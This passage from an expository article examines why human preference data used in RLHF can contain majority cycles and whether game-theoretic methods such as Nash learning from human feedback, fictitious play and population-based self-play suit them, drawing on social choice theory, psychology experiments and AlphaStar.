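# Game-theoretic remedies and the cycles in human preference data

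## How human comparisons become a game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare pairs of responses, a statistical model turns their choices into scores, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in building a chatbot. A newer family of methods does without the scores. It treats the comparisons as payoffs in a two-player game and trains the language model by self-play, against responses from itself or its earlier versions. The aim is a model that no rival could beat more than half the time.

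One reason to treat human comparisons as a game is that preferences can run in a circle. A majority may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no set of scores can reproduce what people chose. Game theorists have long known how to handle circles in contests where each strategy has another that counters it, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is less clear that the same remedy suits human preferences, where nobody is trying to win. Judging whether it does requires a precise account of what a circle in the data is and what the game computes from it.

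### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. This recipe is now one part of post-training, alongside stages such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

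An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat each mark as a draw from a population. P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response A to response B, and the full set of these probabilities for one prompt is the preference table. Since P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to one, half of the table determines the other half. The possible responses are practically unlimited and the marks cover only a small sample of pairs, so a trained model has to fill in the rest.

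Standard RLHF fills it in with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption that dates from 1952. Each response y has one score r(y), and score differences fix the odds of every comparison:

log [ P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The left-hand side is the log odds of A over B. It is zero for an even split and positive when a majority prefers A. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9. The middle one then beats the weakest with probability 2/3, and the strongest beats the weakest with probability 9/10 and the middle one with probability 9/11. The three scores determine the probabilities for every pair. To fit the scores, a program searches for those that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

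The last step concerns the policy, the probability distribution over responses that a model gives for a prompt. Training raises the policy's average score and subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the starting model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

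π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / τ )

so each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when the model's assumption is false. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an independently adjustable score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative, an average that voting theorists call the Borda score. This average depends on which alternatives are in the sample, so adding more weak responses of a particular kind can raise the score of whichever response is good at beating that kind.

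### Majority cycles and circulation

A majority cycle is a loop of responses in which each beats the next with probability above one half. The smallest has three members. In this preference table, each entry is the probability that a judge prefers the response on the left to the one at the top:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

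*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds exactly these numbers by pooling the preferences of three people, each with a consistent ranking. Cycles can also have other causes. To match the majorities, scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). Together these imply r(A) > r(A), which is impossible. A more expressive scoring network or a larger dataset would not remove the contradiction.

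Each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so the fitted model gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-thirds majority. With equal scores, the formula for the ideal policy gives back the reference policy unchanged, so the language model learns nothing from the comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot exactly fit preferences that contain a majority cycle, but it can also fail without one. The exact condition depends on the circulation of each loop of comparisons, which is the sum of the log odds at each step, for example from A to B to C and back to A. If scores exist, the log odds at each step are the difference between two scores. Each score is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so the circulation is zero. Conversely, if the circulation is zero on every loop, all paths between two responses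 give the same total, so one can give some response the score 0 and find all the others by adding log odds along any path. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that Bradley-Terry scores fit a connected set of comparisons if and only if the circulation is zero on every loop.

Xing also gives a three-item example in which it does not vanish although nothing is cyclic in the ordinary sense. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2.0 for B over C. As probabilities:

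| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| **C** | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

All three majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C, but the loop sums to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 because the sizes of the preferences are inconsistent. If A is somewhat better than B, and B is far better than C, then on a single scale A should beat C overwhelmingly, but it wins only 60% of the time. Xing's explanation is that judges pay uneven attention, so they notice what is wrong with C at once when comparing it with B but miss it when comparing it with A.

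The fitted scores are wrong here in a more harmful way than in the symmetric cycle. Against the other two responses, A wins 60% of the time on average, while B wins 64% because it beats C so easily. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks B first, even though a clear majority prefers A to B and A to C. So a poor Bradley-Terry fit shows circulation, but to establish a cycle, researchers still have to show that majority preferences form a loop.

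In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) measure the difference by splitting any table of pairwise comparisons into a score part and a cyclic part. The score part is the set of score differences closest to the table in the least-squares sense, and the cyclic part is the remainder. For three responses with equally many comparisons per pair, the cyclic part is the circulation divided evenly among the three steps.

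| Step | Ranked majorities: log odds | Score part | Cyclic part | Majority cycle: log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The two tables have cyclic parts of almost the same size, so the score part determines whether there is a clear best response. In the table with the majority cycle, the score part is zero, so the cyclic part alone determines the majorities. In the other table, the score difference of 1.07 between A and C exceeds the cyclic part of 0.67, so no majority cycle forms. A majority cycle appears only where the cyclic part exceeds every score difference that runs against it, so cycles are most likely among responses of nearly equal quality. Jiang and colleagues make the same point with an example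 about food. Diners' preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first.

The score part is also close to what RLHF learns. Xing proves that when the log odds are small, the Bradley-Terry fit nearly equals the score part, so reward modelling in effect discards the cyclic part.

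### The preference game

Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which starts from a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Because the model doesn't assign each response a single score, it can represent a cycle.

The next step is to compare policies instead of responses. Draw one response from policy π, another from policy π′, and ask a random judge. The probability that the response from π wins is P(π ≻ π′). Now imagine two players who each pick a policy and receive their own probability of winning. The payoffs always add up to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game is zero-sum in all but the bookkeeping. NLHF looks for the policy

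π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

that is, the policy whose result against its most damaging opponent is as good as possible.

That best guaranteed result is always exactly one half. It cannot be higher, because the opponent can copy π, and a policy wins half the time against itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that it is also no lower. The theorem shows that if the list of options is finite and players may randomise, a player who has to reveal a policy first can guarantee as much as one who chooses second. The second player can guarantee one half by copying, so the first can too. There is therefore a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Voting theorists and computer scientists have repeatedly found this equilibrium policy, under the names maximal lottery, minimax winner and von Neumann winner.

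The equilibrium often involves no randomness. Suppose one response beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Always giving that response guarantees a win rate of at least one half, and any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to it, so the equilibrium is that response alone. In the table with ranked majorities, the game always selects A, while RLHF's scores put B first. The two methods can therefore disagree even without a majority cycle, so a better result for NLHF is not in itself evidence that cycles were the reason. They can also agree, as in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), where the response with the best average win rate was also a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of samples of 64 responses, and the game and the averaging rule chose the same response in those samples.

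With the majority cycle, the equilibrium policy is random. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who always answers A wins two thirds of the time against B, one third against C and half the time against A, for an overall win rate of 1/2 + (b − c)/6. Always answering B wins at a rate of 1/2 + (c − a)/6, and always answering C at 1/2 + (a − b)/6. In equilibrium, none of these rates can exceed one half, so b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. The three probabilities must therefore all be one third.

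When all three majorities in a cycle are the same size, the equilibrium is an even mixture of the three responses, whether the majorities are 51% or unanimous. When the majorities differ, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Munos and colleagues use a slightly uneven cycle to contrast this equilibrium with a policy that simply maximises the Bradley-Terry score. As the majority for A over B goes from slightly larger than the other two to slightly smaller, the equilibrium weights shift by a few percentage points, while the Bradley-Terry policy switches from always answering A to always answering B.

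Practical NLHF adds the same KL penalty as RLHF, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Written out, it looks familiar:

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ )

This is the RLHF formula with a response's fixed score replaced by its probability of beating the policy itself, which changes as the policy changes. The penalty also keeps some probability on every response the starting model could give, so a trained model still varies its answers when a Condorcet winner exists, with or without cycles in the preferences.

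### Who is the second player?

An opponent to train against is hard to find, but Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough. Two identical learners that start from the same point in this game would always make identical updates, so one is redundant. The average of the remaining learner's successive policies approaches the equilibrium. In practice, their algorithm samples several outputs from one model and rewards each by the share of the others it beats.

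The policy also faces no opponent after training. A poker player who always bluffs will meet someone who notices and takes advantage, but when a person asks a chatbot for a summary, no rival is there to exploit its weaknesses. If the second player is only a device for computing the equilibrium policy, that policy needs another justification, perhaps as a fair way of counting votes. If the second player is more than that, someone has to identify the opponent or explain why an unbeatable policy is worth having when nobody is trying to beat it. Critics doubt that either answer is available for the cycles in human preference data.

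## How groups and single people produce the same cycle

The case for treating comparisons as a game depends partly on what causes a cycle, and a preference table doesn't show the cause. The symmetric cycle, with its three majorities of 2/3, can come from people who disagree with one another, a single person who chooses in a particular way, or a judge who has perfectly ordered values but overlooks things. Comparing whole models instead of single responses can also produce a cycle. None of these cases requires anyone to choose a response in order to defeat another, as players do in the contests that gave rise to the theory of equilibrium policies.

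### Consistent people who disagree

Munos and colleagues build the table from three people, each of whom has a private score for every response:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **B** | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **C** | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. Person 1 ranks them C, A, B, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them A, B, C. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. If one of the three, picked at random, judges each comparison, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of people makes up the majority in each comparison.

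An aggregation cycle is a majority cycle that arises from pooling the preferences of people who each rank the options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described the effect in 1785, and voting theorists call it the Condorcet paradox. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) notes that when a population is split among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a cycle appears whenever each ranking's share is below one half. For example, if 40% of people rank the responses ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If one group exceeds half of the population, its ranking wins every vote and there is no cycle.

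McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, showed that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majority preferences, not only three-way loops. Knowing which option wins each pairwise vote is therefore never enough to rule out aggregation as the cause of a cycle.

Their sizes sometimes do. Someone who ranks A, B and C consistently can agree with at most two of the three links, because agreeing with all three would itself be a cycle. Averaging over a population of such people gives

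P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

In the symmetric cycle the sum is exactly 2, so consistent people cannot produce a stronger three-way cycle with equal majorities. If all three links were 70%, the sum would be 2.1, and some judges would have to be inconsistent. This inference holds only if the same population judges all three pairs. If one set of annotators compares A with B and another compares B with C, the sum could exceed 2 even if everyone is consistent.

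Modelling each person separately removes an aggregation cycle. Each of the three people in the example has a clear favourite, so a model given the person's identity would face no cycle. Pásztor and colleagues point out that developers ordinarily train on the pooled preferences of many annotators, although each output has to suit one person's taste. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) also traces intransitive collective preferences to pooling, and lets the preference table vary with a context such as the prompt or the user group. If the user groups coincided with the three rankings, every group's table would have a Condorcet winner. If every group contained the three rankings in equal numbers, each would have the same cycle as before. Collecting more votes from the same pool would measure the 2/3 more precisely but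 would not remove the cycle.

### One person who counts attributes

A cycle in the choices of one person, an individual cycle, needs no disagreement between people. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that circular preferences are what one should predict when people choose on numerous criteria. May asked students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, reproduce the descriptions:

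| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| **B** | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| **C** | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Suppose a student picks whichever candidate is ahead on two of the three attributes, without weighing the attributes against one another. A is more intelligent and wealthier than B, B is more intelligent and better looking than C, and C is better looking and wealthier than A. The student therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is the same cycle Condorcet found in voting, with attributes in place of voters. Of May's 62 students, 17 chose in this cycle and none in the reverse one, which May took as evidence that the 17 were counting attributes.

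Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, finds the same pattern in a more serious choice, a comparison of three universities on research, teaching and external impact, where majority rule seems natural if the criteria matter about equally. An annotator comparing three responses could produce the same cycle if A were the most accurate and the least clear, B the clearest and the most long-winded, and C the briefest and the least accurate. Feld and Grofman, in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, describe the chooser as someone with several perspectives, each with its own ideal, who decides by an internal majority vote.

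Choosing between options by counting the attributes on which each is ahead can lead to a cycle, even if the rule requires a lead on eleven of twelve attributes. Such a rule is very tempting in an example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit, where two options differ on a dozen equally important attributes, trade-offs are hard to judge, and only the order on each attribute is known. With twelve options, a cycle arises if they are ranked 1 to 12 on one attribute and the ranking on each further attribute moves the previous top option to the bottom. Every option is then ahead of the next on all attributes but one, and option 12 is ahead of option 1 in the same way. If twelve voters replace the attributes, the same rankings give an aggregation cycle with majorities of 11/12, so the limit of 2/3 for equal majorities applies only to loops of three.

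A judge who always counts attributes chooses A over B with probability 1, whereas the symmetric cycle has 2/3. If this judge is pooled with one who ranks the responses A, B, C and one who ranks them C, B, A, the probability for each link falls to 2/3. The two who rank disagree on every pair, so the one who counts attributes decides every majority. These three judges produce the same table as Munos's three consistent people, although one of them has cyclic preferences. A single judge could also produce it by letting one randomly chosen attribute decide each comparison. A then beats B two thirds of the time, because two of the three attributes favour A, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

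Researchers would have to ask the same judge about all three pairs to tell these cases apart. Munos's three people would never give a cyclic set of answers, while one in three judges in the mixed group always would. The judge who picks an attribute afresh for every comparison would give a cyclic set a third of the time, so researchers would need to repeat the questions to distinguish this judge from a member of the mixed group. If each annotator sees only one of the three pairs, the marks fit all of these explanations equally well.

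### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who regards intelligence as far more important than experience but knows that intelligence tests are unreliable. The employer therefore ignores any difference of up to three IQ points and, in those cases, hires the more experienced candidate. Bar-Hillel and Margalit supply suitable numbers:

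| | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 115 | 7 |
| **B** | 117 | 3 |
| **C** | 120 | 0 |

A and B are two points apart in intelligence, which the employer ignores, so A wins on experience. B and C are three points apart, which the employer also ignores, so B wins on experience. C and A are five points apart, so C wins on intelligence. The two small differences that the employer ignored add up to one large enough to decide the comparison.

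People can use such a rule without noticing that it can produce a cycle. Tversky tested it with gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. One participant explained that he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, the participant said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

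Psychologists still dispute how much such experiments establish. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concludes that unambiguous evidence of individual cycles is lacking. Part of the difficulty is that a person whose tastes vary can produce a cycle in the same way as a group whose members disagree. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C in one session, B, C, A in the next and C, A, B in a third has a consistent ranking each time, but pooling the sessions produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two of the three sessions.

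Counting attributes and ignoring small differences are both limiting cases of what Tversky calls the additive difference model. The chooser takes the difference between x and y on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φ, and adds up the results. With three attributes, x wins if

φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + φ₃(x₃ − y₃) > 0

If each φ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum equals the weighted total for x minus the weighted total for y. The chooser then behaves as if every option had a single score, so cycles are impossible. Tversky proves that, with three or more attributes and continuous, increasing functions, if any φ is curved, some possible options will form a cycle.

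May's marriage candidates illustrate this. Suppose each candidate scores 3 points for being the best of the three on an attribute, 2 for being in the middle and 1 for being the worst. In the order A, B, C and back to A, each candidate leads the next by one point on two attributes and trails by two points on the third. If the chooser adds up the differences with equal fixed weights, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and every pair is a tie. If the chooser instead responds to the square root of each difference, a two-point gap counts for less than twice a one-point gap. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1.41, which is positive, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the chooser responds to the square of each difference, the sum is 1 + 1 − 4, which is negative, so the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Ignoring one-point differences on every attribute also reverses the cycle. The direction of a cycle is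 therefore a clue to its mechanism, which is why it matters that all 17 of May's students with cyclic preferences had the same cycle. The example also shows that a chooser can use all the information about the options and still have cyclic preferences.

Both kinds of individual cycle disappear if people value each option separately and then compare the values. Tversky expects people to do this more often when they see the options one at a time, and to compare attribute by attribute when the information is presented by attribute. Tversky's participants saw two gambles or two applicants at a time, much as annotators see two responses, so annotators may well be inclined to compare attribute by attribute too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people can make trade-offs across attributes and become more willing to do so when they realise that their preferences form a cycle. They also warn that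 valuing options separately can hide a cycle that the chooser has good reason to follow because the comparison itself matters, as it does for someone who bets on which of two runners will win.

### Policies that beat one another in a circle

In another example, Munos and colleagues use the same nine numbers without any disagreement between judges. The responses are now the integers from 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the larger number. There are three policies, each of which gives one of three numbers with equal probability:

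| Policy | Possible responses | Average | Win rate against the next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 5/9 |
| **2** | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 5/9 |
| **3** | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5/9 (against policy 1) |

When policy 1 is compared with policy 2, there are nine equally likely pairings of numbers. Policy 1 wins five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, while its 9 beats all three of policy 2's numbers. The winner of each of the other two match-ups also wins five pairings in nine. Martin Gardner popularised dice with this property in 1970. These majorities are smaller than the 2/3 in the three-person example because the two policies draw their numbers independently. With three people, whoever judges A also judges B, so only numbers in the same column are compared.

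The judge's preferences over responses contain no cycle. The number 9 beats every other response, and a policy that always answers 9 has a win rate of 5/6 against policy 1 and of 1 against policies 2 and 3. If players in the preference game can choose any policy, the equilibrium is to always answer 9. The cycle among the three original policies matters only if no other policies are available. Finding that three trained models beat one another in a cycle therefore doesn't show that people's preferences over responses are cyclic.

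The three policies also have the same average. They form a circle only because a win rate counts every win equally, whether 9 beats 8 or 9 beats 1. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss when it makes sense to count this way, using examples from the statistician Colin Blyth. In one example, the finishing times of three runners have the same structure as the dice. A bettor who wins a fixed prize for naming the winner of a two-runner race is right to choose in a circle, since only winning counts. The standard objection to circular preferences, that a trader could lead the chooser round forever and charge a small fee for each swap, fails here because a bet on runner C is worth nothing in a race between A and B. Bar-Hillel and Margalit find the reasoning much less convincing when Blyth extends it to someone choosing between pies, because a diner's pleasure depends mostly on the pie they eat and only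 a little, if at all, on whether it beats the other one.

Comparisons between models can also produce the full 2/3. Suppose that A, B and C are models, the columns in the three-person table are three equally common kinds of prompt, and the numbers are the quality of each model's answers. A judge with one consistent standard compares two models at a time on the same prompt. A beats B on two of the three kinds of prompt, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Averaging over prompts has the same effect as pooling people. The remedy is also similar, since no cycle is left if developers send each prompt to the model that handles it best. Ma and colleagues give this kind of routing as a reason to evaluate models prompt by prompt instead of looking for one overall winner. A cycle from this source can appear in a leaderboard that averages over many prompts, but not in a preference table for a single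 prompt.

### A consistent judge who overlooks things

The remaining explanation puts the fault in the measurement. Xing assumes that a judge has an orderly set of values but applies them unevenly. For responses i and j,

log odds of i over j = η(i, j) + β(i, j) · [ R(i) − R(j) ]

R is the value the judge would give a response after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, is how much attention the judge gives the difference in this comparison. The default η covers any pull towards one response from something unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen or a confident tone.

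In Xing's example of ranked majorities, where the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly puts B first, the underlying values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Attention is 0.4 for A and B, 2.0 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C, so the largest difference in value, between A and C, yields log odds of only 0.4. If attention were the same for every pair, it would scale all the differences equally and the Bradley-Terry model would fit perfectly. Pooled data will show the same unevenness, even if each person's attention is constant, when sharper annotators happen to judge some pairs and less careful ones judge others.

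Uneven attention alone cannot produce a majority cycle. Attention multiplies the difference in value between two responses by a number that is never negative, so it cannot make a judge favour the worse one. The judge favours the better response or, with no attention at all, chooses each equally often. The majorities therefore follow the order of the values, and the uneven attention appears only as circulation.

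Defaults change the result. Xing proves that, with a freely chosen default for every pair, the model can reproduce any preference table from any set of underlying values. That much freedom explains very little, since it allows a separate bias for each comparison. But a single ordinary bias is enough when attention is also uneven. Keep the values at 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that C is the longest response and that judges lean towards it by 1.0 in log odds, whatever they compare it with:

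| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | Pull of length | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 1 | 1.69 | −1 | 0.69 |
| C over A | −2 | 0.155 | 1 | 0.69 |

Log odds of 0.69 correspond to a probability of 2/3, so this is the symmetric cycle again. When comparing C with A, the judge hardly notices C's faults and decides by length. Neither uneven attention nor the pull of length would produce the cycle alone. If the judge gave faults the same attention in every comparison, length would only raise C's score by a fixed amount, and the Bradley-Terry model would fit a ranking that is biased but has no cycle.

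To remove this cycle, developers would have to change the conditions under which people judge. If more time or help with checking facts raised the attention on A and C above 0.5, the majority would switch to A and the cycle would disappear. Matching the responses for length would also remove it. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not, because Xing shows that value, attention and bias cannot be separated using labels alone. Xing suggests recording how long judges take, since a slow, evenly split comparison and a quick, decisive one give different information about how far apart the responses are.

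The possible causes, with what remains consistent in each case and what would remove the cycle, are as follows:

| Cause | What is consistent underneath | What would remove the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling people with different rankings | Each person's ranking | Answering each person, or each like-minded group, separately |
| One person counting attributes | The order of the options on each attribute | Trading attributes off and giving each option its own value |
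| One person ignoring small differences | The order of the options on each attribute | Counting every difference in proportion to its size |
| Comparing a few policies by win rate | The judge's ranking of responses | Allowing any policy, including one that always gives the best response |
| Averaging comparisons of models over prompts | The judge's ranking on each prompt | Choosing the best model for each prompt |
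| Uneven attention combined with a bias | The values the judge would hold on reflection | Better conditions for judging, or responses matched on the biasing feature |

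## Why contests between players call for mixing and populations

In a strategic cycle, every strategy is countered by another, so a player who knows the opponent's strategy can choose the one that beats it. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. The cycle comes from the rules of the game, so better data or more careful judging would not remove it. Game theorists developed two remedies for such contests. A player can mix strategies at random, and a developer training a program can keep a population of old strategies for it to practise against.

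### What an opponent can gain

Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors many times. As in the preference game, a win counts as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If Ann always plays rock, Bob will notice, switch to paper and win every round after that. The exploitability of Ann's policy is how far above 1/2, the even result, Bob can score if he knows her policy and plays the best reply.

| Ann's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Bob's best reply | Bob's win rate | Exploitability |
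|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Paper | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any move | 1/2 | 0 |

In the middle row, paper wins half the time and ties a quarter of the time, so Bob's win rate is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, counting a tie as half a win. Against the even mixture, every move wins, ties and loses equally often, so Bob gains nothing from knowing Ann's policy.

This protection means giving up wins against a predictable opponent. If Bob always plays rock, Ann could win every round with paper, but the even mixture would only break even on average. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) describe the equilibrium mixture as a conservative reaction to a new opponent, since it guarantees a tie but doesn't take advantage of the opponent's mistakes. Ann should give up those wins only if Bob might otherwise work out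 what she is doing, and he needs evidence to do that. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) uses a ten-round version of the game, in which players remember the last three rounds, because repetition makes exploitation possible.

### How self-play goes round in circles

A program that learns by playing against itself can get caught in the same cycle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. A program that starts out preferring rock learns to play paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again to beat scissors. Each version beats the one before, so the program appears to improve at every step while making no overall progress.

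Self-play nevertheless works very well in chess and Go. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that it relies on the assumption that any version which beats its predecessor will also beat all earlier versions. This holds if every player has a single level of skill and the more skilled player tends to win. The assumption fails completely in a purely cyclic game, because any gain against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options can be written as the sum of a skill part and a cyclic part, much as Jiang and colleagues split a table of comparisons. Most games have both, so a training method has to improve skill without going round the cycles.

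### Keeping old strategies as opponents

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the learner at each step plays the best reply to the average of all its past play, instead of to its latest strategy. The table below follows a learner that starts with rock and keeps its current move when two moves are equally good.

| Moves added | Total rock, paper, scissors | Best reply to this record | Win rate of that reply |
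|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 100% |
| 3 paper | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 75% |
| 6 scissors | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 65% |
| 9 rock | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 61% |
| 12 paper | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 58% |
| 15 scissors | 10, 15, 21 | Rock | 57% |

The learner still goes from rock to paper to scissors, but each run is longer than the last because it takes more moves to shift the balance of a longer record. The record as a whole becomes harder to exploit. After 20 runs, totaling 571 moves, the best reply to it wins less than 52% of the time. The average approaches one third for each move, but the latest strategy is always a single move that loses to its counter. The guarantee Swamy and colleagues prove for their single learner also concerns the average of its successive policies.

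Those long runs make fictitious play slow. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) avoids them and reaches the equilibrium faster in cyclic games. Finding an exact best reply is also impractical in games with many moves. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapted the method to such games and came close to equilibrium in poker experiments.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put these ideas into one procedure, policy-space response oracles. It keeps a population of trained policies and a table of how they fare against one another. At each round it computes a mixture of the population from the table, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, the procedure can go in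 circles like simple self-play. If it weights all past policies equally, the procedure is fictitious play. It can also use the equilibrium of the table, which in rock-paper-scissors works as follows:

1. The population contains only rock, so the best reply is paper.
2. With rock and paper in the population, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the best reply is scissors.
3. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is one third each, no reply gains anything, and the procedure stops.

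Simple self-play would also go from rock to paper to scissors, but it would then return to rock because scissors would be its only opponent. Lanctot and colleagues point out that rock-paper-scissors is a worst case for this version, since the population must include every strategy before the procedure finds the equilibrium.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared such methods in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields, and in a continuous variant. Both games are highly cyclic, and training against equilibrium mixtures of a population did far better than self-play.

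In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind give two reasons why even fictitious self-play was not enough for StarCraft II. Training equally against all past versions wastes many games on opponents the program already beats, and a rare but effective counter-strategy hardly affects the average. They therefore weight each opponent by (1 − x)^p, where x is the program's win rate against it and p controls how strongly training concentrates on hard opponents. With p = 2, a program that beats three opponents 95%, 70% and 40% of the time plays less than 1% of its games against the first, about 20% against the second and about 80% against the third.

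They also added agents whose job is to expose weaknesses. The resulting league has three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Opponents in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself in 35% of games, past players in 50%, and past exploiters and players it can no longer beat in 15% | To beat every opponent |
| Main exploiter | Mainly the current main agents | To find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All past players | To find flaws common to the whole league |

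In 44 days, league training produced almost 900 players, and the final agents reached ratings above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared plain self-play with an even mixture of self-play and games against past versions. The two had almost the same rating, 1519 and 1540, but plain self-play's worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept old opponents. A player can therefore do well on average and still have a serious weakness. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824.

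Mixing protects a player during a match, while a population keeps training from cycling. For its online matches, DeepMind entered one agent for each of the game's three races, without the rest of the league. By the end of training, the league's equilibrium gave little weight to older players, so the newest agents no longer needed to be mixed with them.

More recent evidence suggests that populations are not always necessary. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured exploitability exactly in five large games with hidden information. In over 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play and on best replies to a population's equilibrium did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's probabilities gradually. So even in real contests, when a method designed for cycles succeeds,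 a simpler one might have succeeded too.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

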